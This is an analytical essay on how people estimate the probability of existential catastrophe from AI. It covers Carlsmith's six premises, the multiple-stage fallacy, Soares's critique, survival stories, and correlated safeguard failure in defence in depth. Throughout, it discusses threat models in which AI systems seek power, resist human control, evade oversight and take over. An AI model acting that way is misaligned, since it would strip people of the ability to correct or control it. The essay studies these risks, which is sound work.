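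People overrate the chance that everything on a list will happen and underrate the chance that at least one thing will. Someone judging at a glance will therefore probably be too hopeful about survival if it requires a long list of successes, and too worried about doom if it requires a long chain of events. Multiplying the probabilities corrects both mistakes in Bar-Hillel's task, where the draws are independent and everyone knows the odds, but people forecasting AI have to supply the odds themselves.

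Those odds also depend on which causes the list names. In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked what share of failures each one caused. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". People who saw it assigned 7.8 percent of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8 percent, but it rose only to 14 percent. Experienced mechanics also allowed too little for missing branches. People gave a cause more weight when the diagram split it into two branches.

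In *Support Theory*, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) proposed a general explanation for such results. They argued that people judge how likely a description is by how much support for it comes to mind, relative to the alternative, and that spelling out the parts of a category brings more support to mind. They asked Stanford students about causes of death. The average answer for natural causes as a single category was 58 percent, but the averages for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 percent. The average for unnatural causes as a single category was 32 percent, but the averages for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53 percent.

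Someone who reads fifteen ways for humanity to fail will therefore tend to find failure more likely than someone who reads only the word "failure". A list of fifteen ways for humanity to avoid failure should have the opposite effect. Estimates based on the longer list may still be more accurate. The people who saw the shortened car diagram were further from the truth because they had forgotten about ignition systems. But the researchers could tell who was wrong about cars and causes of death by checking repair records and death certificates.

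### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known staged estimate of AI risk is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He first circulated it as a draft in April 2021, while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked how likely AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power in ways nobody intended. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining or losing power over people would mean for those plans.

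Each premise assumes the ones above it. The right-hand column has the figures that Soares offered in reply.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
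| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| The problem grows until roughly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith raised his 5 percent estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022, and *AI Probability Trees*, a short summary of the report, notes that he no longer fully endorses the figures for the separate premises. Even in 2021 he was unsure of them, and he gave a range of 0.1 to 40 percent for the final answer.

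As soon as Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* appeared, Rob Bensinger objected in the discussion under it that a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 means 95 percent confidence that none will come, which seemed very high to him. He argued that if catastrophe really is on its way, a long and careful study should not end up nearly certain of the opposite unless something is wrong with its method, and he guessed that the problem was the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith replied that refusing to split up a claim is also risky, because it can hide how many separate things must be true for the claim to hold. Another commenter doubted that chains of six probabilities had ever produced much insight, and contrasted them with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work. Carlsmith thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* could also be read as a chain of premises, but without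 numbers, which leaves its estimate of doom unclear.

### Soares's critique and Carlsmith's answer

Soares argued against the method in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), which includes Carlsmith's replies. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each step will assign it a probability near one half, so an argument with n steps will come out near 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent, and three steps give 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's report has a six-step version and a three-step version, and his 5 percent estimate lies between these values, close to their geometric mean. Soares feared that the estimate came mostly from the form of the argument.

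He tried the exercise himself. For the three-step version he gave 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He then did the six-step version off the cuff and got 69 percent. He took the eight-point drop as a sign that he too was failing to condition properly, and said his real estimate was higher than either.

Soares suggested two remedies. One is to count more of the alternative routes to the same outcome. The other is to let the probabilities of later steps get so close to 1 that splitting the argument into more steps couldn't drive the answer down. He reasoned that if two surprising stages that somebody named in advance have already happened, some underlying force is probably pushing events through all of the stages.

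Carlsmith had also tried to guard against bias by restating his premises positively in an appendix. In that version, humanity survives if advanced systems don't arrive by 2070, or if alignment turns out to be manageable, or if people correct the failures, and so on. Soares answered that this changes nothing because these are the same premises negated, so moderate guesses that give doom a 1 in 64 chance still give survival 63 in 64. He argued that a real check wouldTreat survival as the outcome that requires several things to go right. In his example, humanity reaches 2070 alive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to be modest might assign these 50, 75 and 60 percent, which leaves a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares stressed that these were not his own numbers.

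With six such requirements, the modest forecaster would put survival at 1.6 percent. The same habit can therefore yield a P(doom) of about 2 percent or about 98 percent, depending on which side's list the forecaster fills in. Soares thought the hard part was reconciling the two chains.

Soares's suspicion about Carlsmith's figure is harder to defend. If moderate guesses at each step were making the result low, cutting six steps to three should have raised it considerably, yet Carlsmith's three-step version also comes to about 5 percent. Carlsmith may have chosen the three numbers to agree with the six, which would make the match weak evidence that the estimate is right. But it does suggest that he had a view of the total and wasn't simply accepting whatever the steps produced. Soares's own estimates moved by only eight percentage points when the format changed, while he and Carlsmith were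 more than sixty points apart on the same six questions.

Carlsmith replied that every argument has a "true conjunctiveness", the number of separate things it requires, and that a good formulation shows exactly that many. For example, the prediction that next New Year's Day lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, should be assessed by listing the parts and multiplying, and it would be silly to call that a fallacy. He thought the case for doom needs at least two stages, since AI has to arrive and everyone then has to die of it, and that three was close to the minimum.

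Carlsmith wanted any factor that drives several premises at once to be a premise itself. If Trump's chances at every hurdle depended on whether he was an unusually good campaigner, a forecaster should ask about that directly, and then add the chance that he wins without being one. The model with a competent and an incompetent world follows this advice. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates were a fast and concentrated take-off in AI abilities, general civilizational incompetence, and the hypothesis that Yudkowsky is "right about stuff in general". But he doubted that all the premises are correlated. The difficulty of alignment seems to be a technical fact with no causal link to how well governments respond. Any correlation between the two would come from the forecaster's uncertainty about whose picture of the world to trust.

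Carlsmith also questioned the claim that humanity needs all three items in Soares's example. He argued that there must be some chance of surviving if AI arrives within 20 years, or if a less competent research community faces an easy version of the problem. Adding that chance raises the probability of survival above 22.5 percent. Here Carlsmith applied Yudkowsky's warning about overlooked alternatives to a pessimist's list. Soares agreed that some arguments are naturally conjunctive and others disjunctive, but maintained that the case for survival is conjunctive.

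### What the reviewers' numbers reveal

Twelve reviewers of the report, Soares among them, gave estimates of catastrophe by 2070, ranging from 0.00002 percent, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77 percent, from Soares. Half were at or below 2 percent. Thorstad's total is so small mainly because of two answers, a 0.1 percent chance that alignment proves much harder than the alternative and a 0.5 percent chance that damaging failures grow into the disempowerment of humanity. A six-step format doesn't force everyone towards 1 in 64, since people willing to give extreme answers can reach almost any total.

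The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who also raised the multiple-stage fallacy, gave answers that multiply to about 44 percent but put his overall estimate at 65 percent. Another forecaster, Eli Lifland, worried in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the report's framing might bias everyone's estimates downward. The report frames the question as whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe, when it could be framed as whether humanity will reach a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. Lifland's own steps multiply to 30 percent, and he put the chance of catastrophe from AI of any kind at roughly 35 to 40 percent.

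The reviewers' answers to different steps are also correlated. Ten of them gave separate probabilities that alignment would be difficult and that damaging failures would end in disempowerment. The five most worried about alignment, all at 65 percent or more, averaged 76 percent on disempowerment, while the other five averaged 35 percent. In *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), the blogger AronT calculated such correlations for every pair of steps, found a similar pattern, and attributed it to general habits of thought. On this account, someone who expects sudden jumps in many areas of life will expect alignment to break suddenly and takeovers to happen quickly. Someone who thinks that incentives usually beat caution will expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them badly.

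AronT warns readers to put almost no trust in the statistics, which come from about a dozen people and from coefficients that are not independent of each other. The statistics also measure how opinions vary between reviewers, not whether any one reviewer conditioned badly, so Thorstad and Soares could each be perfectly consistent. Still, the pattern makes it plausible that sceptics don't update enough when they imagine the early steps coming true. They should start to doubt the general outlook that made those steps seem unlikely, but this is hard to do on demand. AronT adds that people usually make these estimates because somebody disagrees with them. If the early steps go the other side's way, they should give that side some trust about the later ones, even if they still can't see why it was right.

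### The fallacy in reverse

This criticism also applies in reverse. A person who lists many separate routes to disaster, overrates each one a little and combines them will reach a figure that is much too high. Suppose there are ten independent routes and each has a 5 percent chance of leading to disaster. The chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. If the person puts each route at 10 percent, the total rises to about 65 percent. People seldom do this calculation openly. They more often say that the case for doom is disjunctive and rely on the length of the list to persuade, so readers can't see how likely they think each route is. Soares's 2022 list gives no probabilities, so there are none to combine wrongly, but readers also can't check them for exaggeration. A disjunctive argument goes wrong in this way only if the probabilities assigned to its routes are too high.

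A forecaster commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noticed the same symmetry in 2021. The commenter wrote that good forecasters often split questions into steps, though usually fewer than six, and that in geopolitics this tends to correct a bias. People hear of a border clash and overrate the chance of war because they forget how many other things have to happen first. But a forecaster can also go wrong by noticing several paths to an outcome, finding none of them too improbable, and concluding that the outcome must be very likely.

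In a fictional dialogue about AI alignment, a pessimist called Doomimir argues that perhaps two dozen things will change between the time when people can still correct their AI systems and the time when they can't, and that even if developers anticipate three-quarters of these changes, some of their solutions will fail on the first critical try. His opponent, Simplicia, asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose the true probability of a claim is 90 percent, and someone presents it as a chain of 24 sub-claims. A listener who gives each sub-claim a 95 percent chance and treats them as independent will get 29 percent (0.95²⁴). To get 90 percent, the listener would have to give each one about 99.6 percent, which sounds absurdly confident.

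Simplicia draws a comparison with programs that make pictures from text. These programs exist because a system that learns one thing, such as what hands look like, is well on its way to learning the others, such as what birds look like, which colours go together and which compositions please people. A sceptic could have said that a program must get all of these right and that this was hopeless. Doomimir calls Simplicia's question stupid and doesn't answer it.

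In reply, one reader pointed out that the first image generators were terrible, and that developers could improve them over many attempts because a bad picture harms nobody. The comparison therefore supports Simplicia on correlation but does not count against Yudkowsky's premise that there is only one try. Whether 95 percent is too low for each of the 24 changes depends on how similar the changes are to one another and how much developers can learn about them in advance from weaker systems.

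### A five-stage estimate of 2.6 percent

The most recent quarrel over the fallacy concerns how Bentham's Bulldog reached his 2.6 percent for misalignment, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He lists five ways out. He gives a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents and a 70 percent chance that ordinary training leaves them acceptably aligned. If it doesn't, there is a 70 percent chance that better alignment methods work. If those fail too, there is a 60 percent chance that people shut the technology down after a near miss, and finally a 20 percent chance that the AI could not defeat humanity anyway. Catastrophe requires all five to fail:

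0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, since he had explicitly conditioned each stage on the failure of the others. He contrasted this with Silver's forecast, where success at the first three hurdles made success at the rest very likely. He also pointed to the opposite mistake, in which people forget to multiply the probabilities and believe a story that needs many things to be true.

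Harms replied that Bentham's Bulldog commits all three of Yudkowsky's errors, and that telling oneself "I am conditioning" does not prevent them. His best evidence is that Bentham's Bulldog counts some reasons for optimism twice. Bentham's Bulldog expects better methods to work partly because developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) and train it in many environments, but at that stage of the argument, ordinary training of this kind has already failed. Harms would merge the two alignment stages into one with a 91 percent chance of success, which looks much bolder than two separate chances of 70 percent. If the failure of ordinary training cuts the chance that better methods work from 70 to 40 percent, the total risk doubles to 5.2 percent.

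A commenter under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* defended the stage about ordinary training. The commenter pointed out that Harms had attacked one technique, training an AI on human ratings of its answers, whereas Bentham's Bulldog meant today's alignment methods in general. Harms accepted that much of that part of his essay might fail. But the correction makes the double counting worse, because if the earlier stage already covers all of today's methods, the later one can count only methods that nobody has invented yet.

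Harms also objects to taking an "outside view" of each step, which means using a rough default figure for questions one knows little about. He imagines someone who gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in any particular year, because 99 percent feels reasonable for a year like 2093. Over a century, that compounds to a 63 percent chance that everyone dies. Harms intends the example to look silly, and it shows that carelessly splitting a forecast into steps can inflate P(doom) as easily as shrink it.

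Harms then breaks a forecast into steps himself. For a near miss to save humanity, he says, the AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, they have to band together against it, they have to win, and they have to ban the technology more or less permanently. He quotes a remark by his opponent, Bentham's Bulldog, that five steps at 80 percent each come to about one in three, which is well below the 60 percent Bentham's Bulldog assigns. But the five steps are hardly independent, since people who have just united to defeat a frightening AI would be unusually willing to ban it. The one-in-three figure is therefore open to the same complaint that Harms makes about the original forecast.

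Harms would prefer just two stages, whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether things turn out fine if they do. Bentham's Bulldog would then have to defend a 97 percent chance that things turn out fine, and Harms thinks anyone that optimistic is either overconfident or uninformed. Using two stages makes the claim easier to see but leaves out the reasoning behind it. The number of stages also matters less here than one estimate, the 70 percent chance that ordinary training works. With that estimate, the risk can't exceed 27 percent (0.9 × 0.3) even if every later safeguard is certain to fail. To get a risk above 90 percent from the same five stages, a person would have to think each one about 98 percent likely to go wrong. Harms calls the disagreement about ordinary training the least tractable of all.

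## Must every safeguard work, or can one make up for another?

Soares argues that humanity has to get nearly everything on his list right, whereas Bentham's Bulldog describes five stages at which a single success would save everyone. This difference can affect the chance of survival more than any disagreement about the individual safeguards. If five independent safeguards each have a 50 percent chance of working, the chance of survival is about 3 percent when all five are required and about 97 percent when any one is enough.

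### Three safeguards at 50 percent each

Suppose governance, company practice and alignment research each have a 50 percent chance of working. If they are independent, the eight combinations of success and failure are equally likely. All three work in one of the eight, at least two work in four, and at least one works in seven. If they are perfectly correlated, either all three work or none do.

| What survival requires | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
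|---|---|---|
| All three safeguards | 12.5% | 50% |
| Any two | 50% | 50% |
| Any one | 87.5% | 50% |

Correlation therefore raises the chance of survival when every safeguard must work and lowers it when one is enough. The model with a competent and an incompetent world gives results between those for independence and perfect correlation. With three safeguards, it gives a 35 percent chance of survival if all must work and 69 percent if one is enough. When two of the three must work, the effect depends on how reliable the safeguards are. If each has a 30 percent chance of working, perfect correlation raises the chance of survival from 22 to 30 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, it lowers the chance of survival from 97 to 90 percent.

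Soares treats correlation as good news, and he is right when every safeguard must work. But it makes things worse for anyone hoping that companies or researchers will step in if governments fail. The incompetence premise thus weakens both the argument from a long list and a common reply to it, that with so many people working on the problem, something will probably work. If one common cause determined whether every safeguard worked, the chance of success would depend only on the chance of competence, whether the safeguards were all required or were backups for one another.

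### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) work out in detail what follows if the safeguards are backups. They start from a two-premise argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe two ways for each to fail. In a "technical plateau", scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful. In the "alignment" story, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In the "oversight" story, people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

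The estimates cover the next few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. A world governed by AI systems counts as survival if people keep a good deal of personal freedom. Destruction is therefore narrower than AI catastrophe, which includes any permanent loss of control over the future.

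Doom is the conjunctive outcome in this model, because all four stories must fail. The authors compare it to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up, and to a series of biased coin tosses. Humanity survives if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the second coin, and so on, and only four tails in a row are fatal. With T, C, A and O for the failure of each story in turn:

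P(destruction) = P(T) × P(C | T) × P(A | T and C) × P(O | T and C and A)

The table gives estimates for several imaginary forecasters. Each figure in the upper rows is the chance that a story comes true if the stories above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
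| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Destruction | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures as unreasonable and conclude that the risk is at least about 5 percent. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 percent still accepts a 20 percent chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the total risk below 5 percent, that person must be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight will then succeed. But the same calculation also makes near-certainty of doom hard to justify. A P(doom) above 90 percent requires each of the four stories to have less than about a 3 percent chance, well below what even the pessimist allows.

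The estimates depend on how serious the obstacles to each story are. The authors cite recent progress and the money and talent going into AI as reasons to doubt a technical plateau. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though every country would gain from advanced AI. The authors expect alignment to fail because AI systems will compete with people for resources and will have reason to resist human control.

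Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that conflict does not entail destruction. Nation-states also pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict, but that alone is not a strong reason to expect them to destroy humanity. One would want to know how and why they might do it. Svarc also accepts that power is useful for almost any goal, but points out that one can't infer from this how much power an agent will seek or what it will sacrifice to get it. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always better for him.

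If the pessimist in the table raised their estimate of the chance that alignment succeeds from 10 to 90 percent, the estimated risk would fall from 66 to 7 percent, though Svarc does not claim that it will succeed. One strong safeguard can make up for three weak ones, so badly overestimating one safeguard can also hide most of the risk.

The conditional probabilities account for correlation if the forecaster estimates them correctly. Cappelen and colleagues call the obstacles to the four stories "structurally independent", but they later acknowledge some overlap. For instance, if AI systems are in strategic conflict with humanity, alignment has failed and oversight has become harder. Engineers have measured how often backup pumps and generators fail together, but nobody has comparable records for bans and alignment methods.

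Bentham's Bulldog's *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* has the same difficulty. It says that even a 90 percent chance of failure at each of his five stages gives only a 59 percent chance that all five fail. A commenter objected that errors in the 90 percent estimates would be correlated. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two views, one on which every stage is certain to fail and another on which each stage has an 80 percent chance of failing. The average chance of failure is 90 percent for each stage, but the chance that all five fail is 66 percent. Each failure is evidence for the first view, so the forecaster should raise the estimates for later stages above 90 percent.

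### Dung's upper and lower bounds

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, praised the survival-story method but argued that it tends to overestimate the risk, because people will overlook some ways of surviving. His main example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned and beyond anyone's control, where none takes over because the others might stop it. Dung compares this to the human world, where no individual can destroy everyone and large groups that might want to would struggle to coordinate.

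Cappelen and colleagues count such a stand-off as a special case of oversight. Dung answers that the label does not matter, because a forecaster who wasn't thinking of the stand-off when estimating the chance of oversight will have left it out. Adding a fifth story called "anything else" does not help either, since nobody can judge the probability of scenarios they have not thought of.

Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on P(doom). Ordinary arguments for doom, such as Carlsmith's six premises, describe particular routes to catastrophe and may miss others, so they give a lower bound. He recommends using both, and adds that if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

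The logic holds if the probabilities are correct. If AI destroys humanity, every survival story has failed, so the chance of destruction can't exceed the chance that they all fail. But forecasters can only guess at these chances. A forecaster who gives each of the four stories a 50 percent chance will calculate an upper bound of 6 percent. If each story really has a 10 percent chance, the chance that they all fail is 66 percent. The estimate will be too high if forecasters overlook stories and too low if they overrate them, and nobody knows which error is larger. Tversky and Koehler's experiments suggest that overrating is a real danger, because people judge a possibility more likely once its parts are spelled out.

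Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing about AI answers 50 percent to every question. Four survival stories then give an upper bound of 6.25 percent, and Carlsmith's six premises give a lower bound of 1.6 percent. The resulting range contains no information about AI, even though it looks narrow and well supported.

The test for conflicts works best on one person's estimates. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6 percent would be an upper bound on the risk from misalignment, and the 69 percent that Soares got from Carlsmith's premises would be a lower bound, but the conflict between these figures shows only that the two men disagree. If one person's two calculations conflict, that person's estimates are inconsistent, provided that both concern the same outcome. Definitions of the outcome vary. Carlsmith, for example, counts a permanent loss of power by nearly all humans, but Cappelen and colleagues would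 call some forms of that survival.

Software can help people find which of their guesses most affect their P(doom). The 2026 project *We made a map of the doom debate*, by Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, arranges the possible threats in a tree. Users enter their own probabilities and see how much their P(doom) moves when they change an assumption, though they still need evidence for the numbers they enter.

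### Which of Soares's conditions are strictly required?

Soares concedes that some of his conditions trade off against each other, and many of them have substitutes. As he says, a developer needs a long lead only if its rivals are reckless. Leaks and schisms are dangerous mainly because they shorten the lead or pass the technology to careless people, so they would matter less if governments controlled the necessary computer chips. A company's managers wouldn't need to be good at telling real alignment solutions from fake ones if any competent engineer could test them.

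Humanity doesn't even need a developer who can use AGI to prevent the world's destruction if governments prevent it themselves, as MIRI now hopes they will. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes one way, in which countries build the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. They might then halt frontier development worldwide until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. During such a halt, humanity can survive without meeting most of Soares's technical and organizational conditions.

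Because substitutes are possible, an argument for doom can't treat each missed condition as fatal in itself. But a substitute may be as unlikely as the condition it replaces. A worldwide halt, for example, may require more competence than anything on the original list.

Carlsmith's objection to Soares's three-condition example, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, can be put in numbers. If humanity has a 20 percent chance of surviving without the full set, and is sure to survive with it, the total rises from 22.5 to 38 percent. The general formula is:

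P(survival) = P(all conditions hold) × P(survival | all hold) + P(at least one fails) × P(survival | at least one fails)

With a list as long as Soares's, the first product may be tiny. Nearly all the chance of survival then comes from the second, and a P(doom) above 90 percent requires that humanity almost always dies out if it misses at least one condition. That seems too strict for a world that misses only one condition out of fifteen. The incompetence premise helps Soares here, because it implies that a world that misses one condition usually misses many. In the two-world model with ten conditions, about four-fifths of the worlds that miss at least one are incompetent, and they miss eight on average. The remaining fifth are competent worlds that mostly miss just one. If half of these competent worlds survived anyway, the overall chance of survival would rise from 24 to 32 percent.

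Carlsmith was not sure what "the probability that you need all three" means, since it seems to be a probability about what one's own probability should be. He suggested asking instead how convinced a person would be after much more thought. He also offered a shorter argument with two questions: whether AGI will arrive by 2070, and how likely Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI are to be right about what happens then. According to Bensinger's summary in the same exchange, most of Soares's hope for the future comes from some surprise Soares has not thought of. Dung expects forecasters to miss survival stories of this kind.

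Alex Lintz developed a more flexible version after talking with Soares. In *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe*, the pillars are technical alignment, safety-conscious decisions about deployment, and coordination between the organizations that could deploy AGI. Humanity needs a total of 100 points, which could come from scoring about 33 on each pillar, or 90 on one and 5 on each of the others. Each pillar needs a minimum score, because even a cheap and simple alignment method is useless if the leading developers don't adopt it.

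Lintz illustrates the trade-offs with short scenarios. In one, researchers find a complete alignment solution that is easy to apply, and it saves the world despite fierce competition and poor leadership. In another, the United States and China both understand the danger but can't reach an agreement and make little technical progress. Neither dares to deploy its AGI, and the stalemate lasts for decades, until emulated human minds solve alignment. In a third, which goes worse, a company with a strong alignment team hears a false report that a rival is about to deploy, and rushes out its own system first.

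He expects success on the pillars to be correlated, so he warns against multiplying three 10 percent chances as if they were independent. Success on one pillar can also make another easier. A reliable way to read an AGI's mind might earn 60 points for technical alignment and then, with little extra effort, 60 more for deployment decisions, because everyone could see which systems were safe.

Whether correlation helps in this model depends on how high the scores tend to be. Ignoring the minimum, suppose each pillar is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. The total has an 83 percent chance of reaching 100 if the scores are independent and a 67 percent chance if they are always equal. If the range is instead 0 to 40, which is closer to MIRI's outlook, the chances are 2 percent and 17 percent. Lintz questions how literally anyone can take the points, and whether "50% success" on a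 pillar means anything.

His model also assumes that deploying an unaligned AGI almost certainly kills everyone, the premise that titotal found missing from Soares's list. As further evidence that human intelligence is poor, Bensinger pointed out that the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers mentally in under a second. But a pocket calculator can, and no one fears calculators, so the gap in ability must be much broader to support a prediction of human defeat.

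Bensinger claims only that at least one early system would be capable enough to win. He counts a system as early if people build it within about five years of starting to build one that could do all the work of human engineers in some hard science. Under this claim, earlier systems could misbehave and lose. People could learn from those failures, so they would not have to foresee every lethal problem before the first AGI existed. They would still have to solve the remaining problems before somebody built a system strong enough to win.

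Surviving one AGI also doesn't guarantee surviving the others. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* puts the risk from a single AGI at about 5 percent and the overall risk at roughly 25 percent, because people will probably build a very large number of them. If the systems were independent and equally dangerous, five or six would bring the risk to 25 percent. The estimate is no higher for a much larger number because it treats the systems' outcomes as highly correlated and includes expected improvements in alignment and monitoring.

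### Reaching a safe state that lasts

Lifland's objection to Carlsmith's report makes survival look harder. He wants forecasters to think about AI the way players think about strategy board games, in which they aim for "win conditions", positions from which they are confident of winning. Avoiding disaster with one system leaves humanity exposed to the next developer, so humanity must eventually reach a state in which there is almost no chance that anyone builds a misaligned AI that causes disaster. He suggests that some intermediate states might be stable enough to aim for first. For example, the major developers might slow down and use weaker, aligned AI systems to watch for dangerous ones while researchers did a great deal of alignment work.

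Carlsmith replied that asking for a near-ideal future would bring in misuse, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a state in which nobody deploys systems that would disempower it, and that his report could have stressed this more. Reaching that state is closer to a strict requirement than most items on Soares's list, though the requirement doesn't specify how humanity gets there. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks humanity doesn't need an elaborate plan to survive.

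Small risks add up if the safe state has to last, because safety in one century can't make up for extinction in another. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a 2026 post about the survival of civilizations in general, gives the example of a 1 percent risk of extinction per century. At that rate, the chance of surviving is 90 percent over 1,000 years, 37 percent over 10,000 and 0.004 percent over 100,000.

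Cappelen and colleagues use similar reasoning against oversight. Human supervisors, regulations and off switches all fail sometimes, and AI systems keep gaining abilities that older safety methods were not designed for. Even if AI also helps people improve safety, danger will sometimes grow faster than safety. Developers with a perfectly safe system will also be tempted to make it more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues note that small risks accumulate only if they are not perfectly correlated, the same effect as in the first row of the three-safeguard table. In *Stages of Survival*, the blogger thezvi adds that alignment might have to hold through many extremely rapid cycles of change, unless people have some other lasting protection, such as AI systems that keep respecting people's property rights.

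Humanity can have a good chance of lasting survival even if it faces some risk at the start. If the risk is 1 percent in the first century and halves each century after that, the chance of surviving forever is about 98 percent. The long-run danger therefore depends on whether the risk keeps falling, and Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it will.

Soares's estimate of more than 90 percent covers only "our lifetimes". A worldwide halt that lasted a century and then collapsed would fail Lifland's test but still prevent the catastrophe Soares predicts. Lifland's argument therefore supports a high P(doom) over thousands of years better than it supports Soares's figure.

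### Is survival a tiny share of the possible outcomes?

Soares writes that most of the "outcome space" is full of ruin. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* extends that idea to every civilization, with or without AI. It argues that a civilization survives for the long term in only an astronomically small fraction of all possible states, much as few arrangements of a watch's parts will tell the time. It also warns that this model could easily be wrong.

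In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares arguments of this kind to a common creationist argument. Creationists argue that so few of a protein's possible sequences would function that nature could not have found one at random. But evolution doesn't pick proteins at random, since it keeps what works and builds on it. Similarly, only one code in 10,000 opens a four-digit lock, but an owner who knows the code opens it every time. We can infer little from the share of outcomes that are good without knowing how people move towards some outcomes and away from others.

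*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* does offer such an account. Its author accepts that a specific and powerful mechanism can make things go right, but argues that civilization lacks one because people who spend resources on long-term survival lose ground to competitors who don't. One reader replied that countries did cooperate to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and that by this logic mosquitoes, which are also complex systems, should be easy to wipe out. The author conceded that the more hopeful picture could easily be correct. By then they were arguing about how well people cooperate against shared dangers, which counting possible outcomes cannot settle.

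## How often do backup safeguards fail together?

Engineers have studied for decades how often backup machines and computer programs fail together, and researchers have recently made similar measurements for AI models. Anyone estimating how often laws, company practices and alignment research would fail together has to extrapolate from these better-studied cases.

Safety engineers call several layers of protection "defence in depth". Nuclear plant operators, for example, try to run the plant reliably, but they also watch for faults and keep emergency plans. In the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which Cappelen and colleagues borrowed for their survival stories, each layer is a slice and its weaknesses are the holes.

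Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that OpenAI lists defence in depth as a core safety principle and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse. To show why correlation matters, they consider ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

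### Two generators and a shared cause

Suppose a plant has two emergency generators, and each fails to start in 1 percent of power cuts. If the failures are independent, both generators fail in about one of every 10,000 power cuts. But the generators may share a tank of bad fuel or a basement that floods, or the same mechanic may have made the same mistake on both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat) defines it as a single event that affects several components or functions.

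The simplest way to allow for such events is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. The model assumes, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, that a shared cause disables every component in the group at once. For two generators that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the sum is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009², or about 0.11 percent. That is about eleven times the figure for independent generators, and shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of the joint failures.

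A third generator would cut the risk from one in 10,000 to one in a million if all three were independent. With β at 10 percent, it cuts the risk only from 0.108 to 0.1 percent, and adding more generators can't get it below βp, which is 0.1 percent. The plant would reduce the risk more by putting one generator on a hill or buying one that runs on different fuel.

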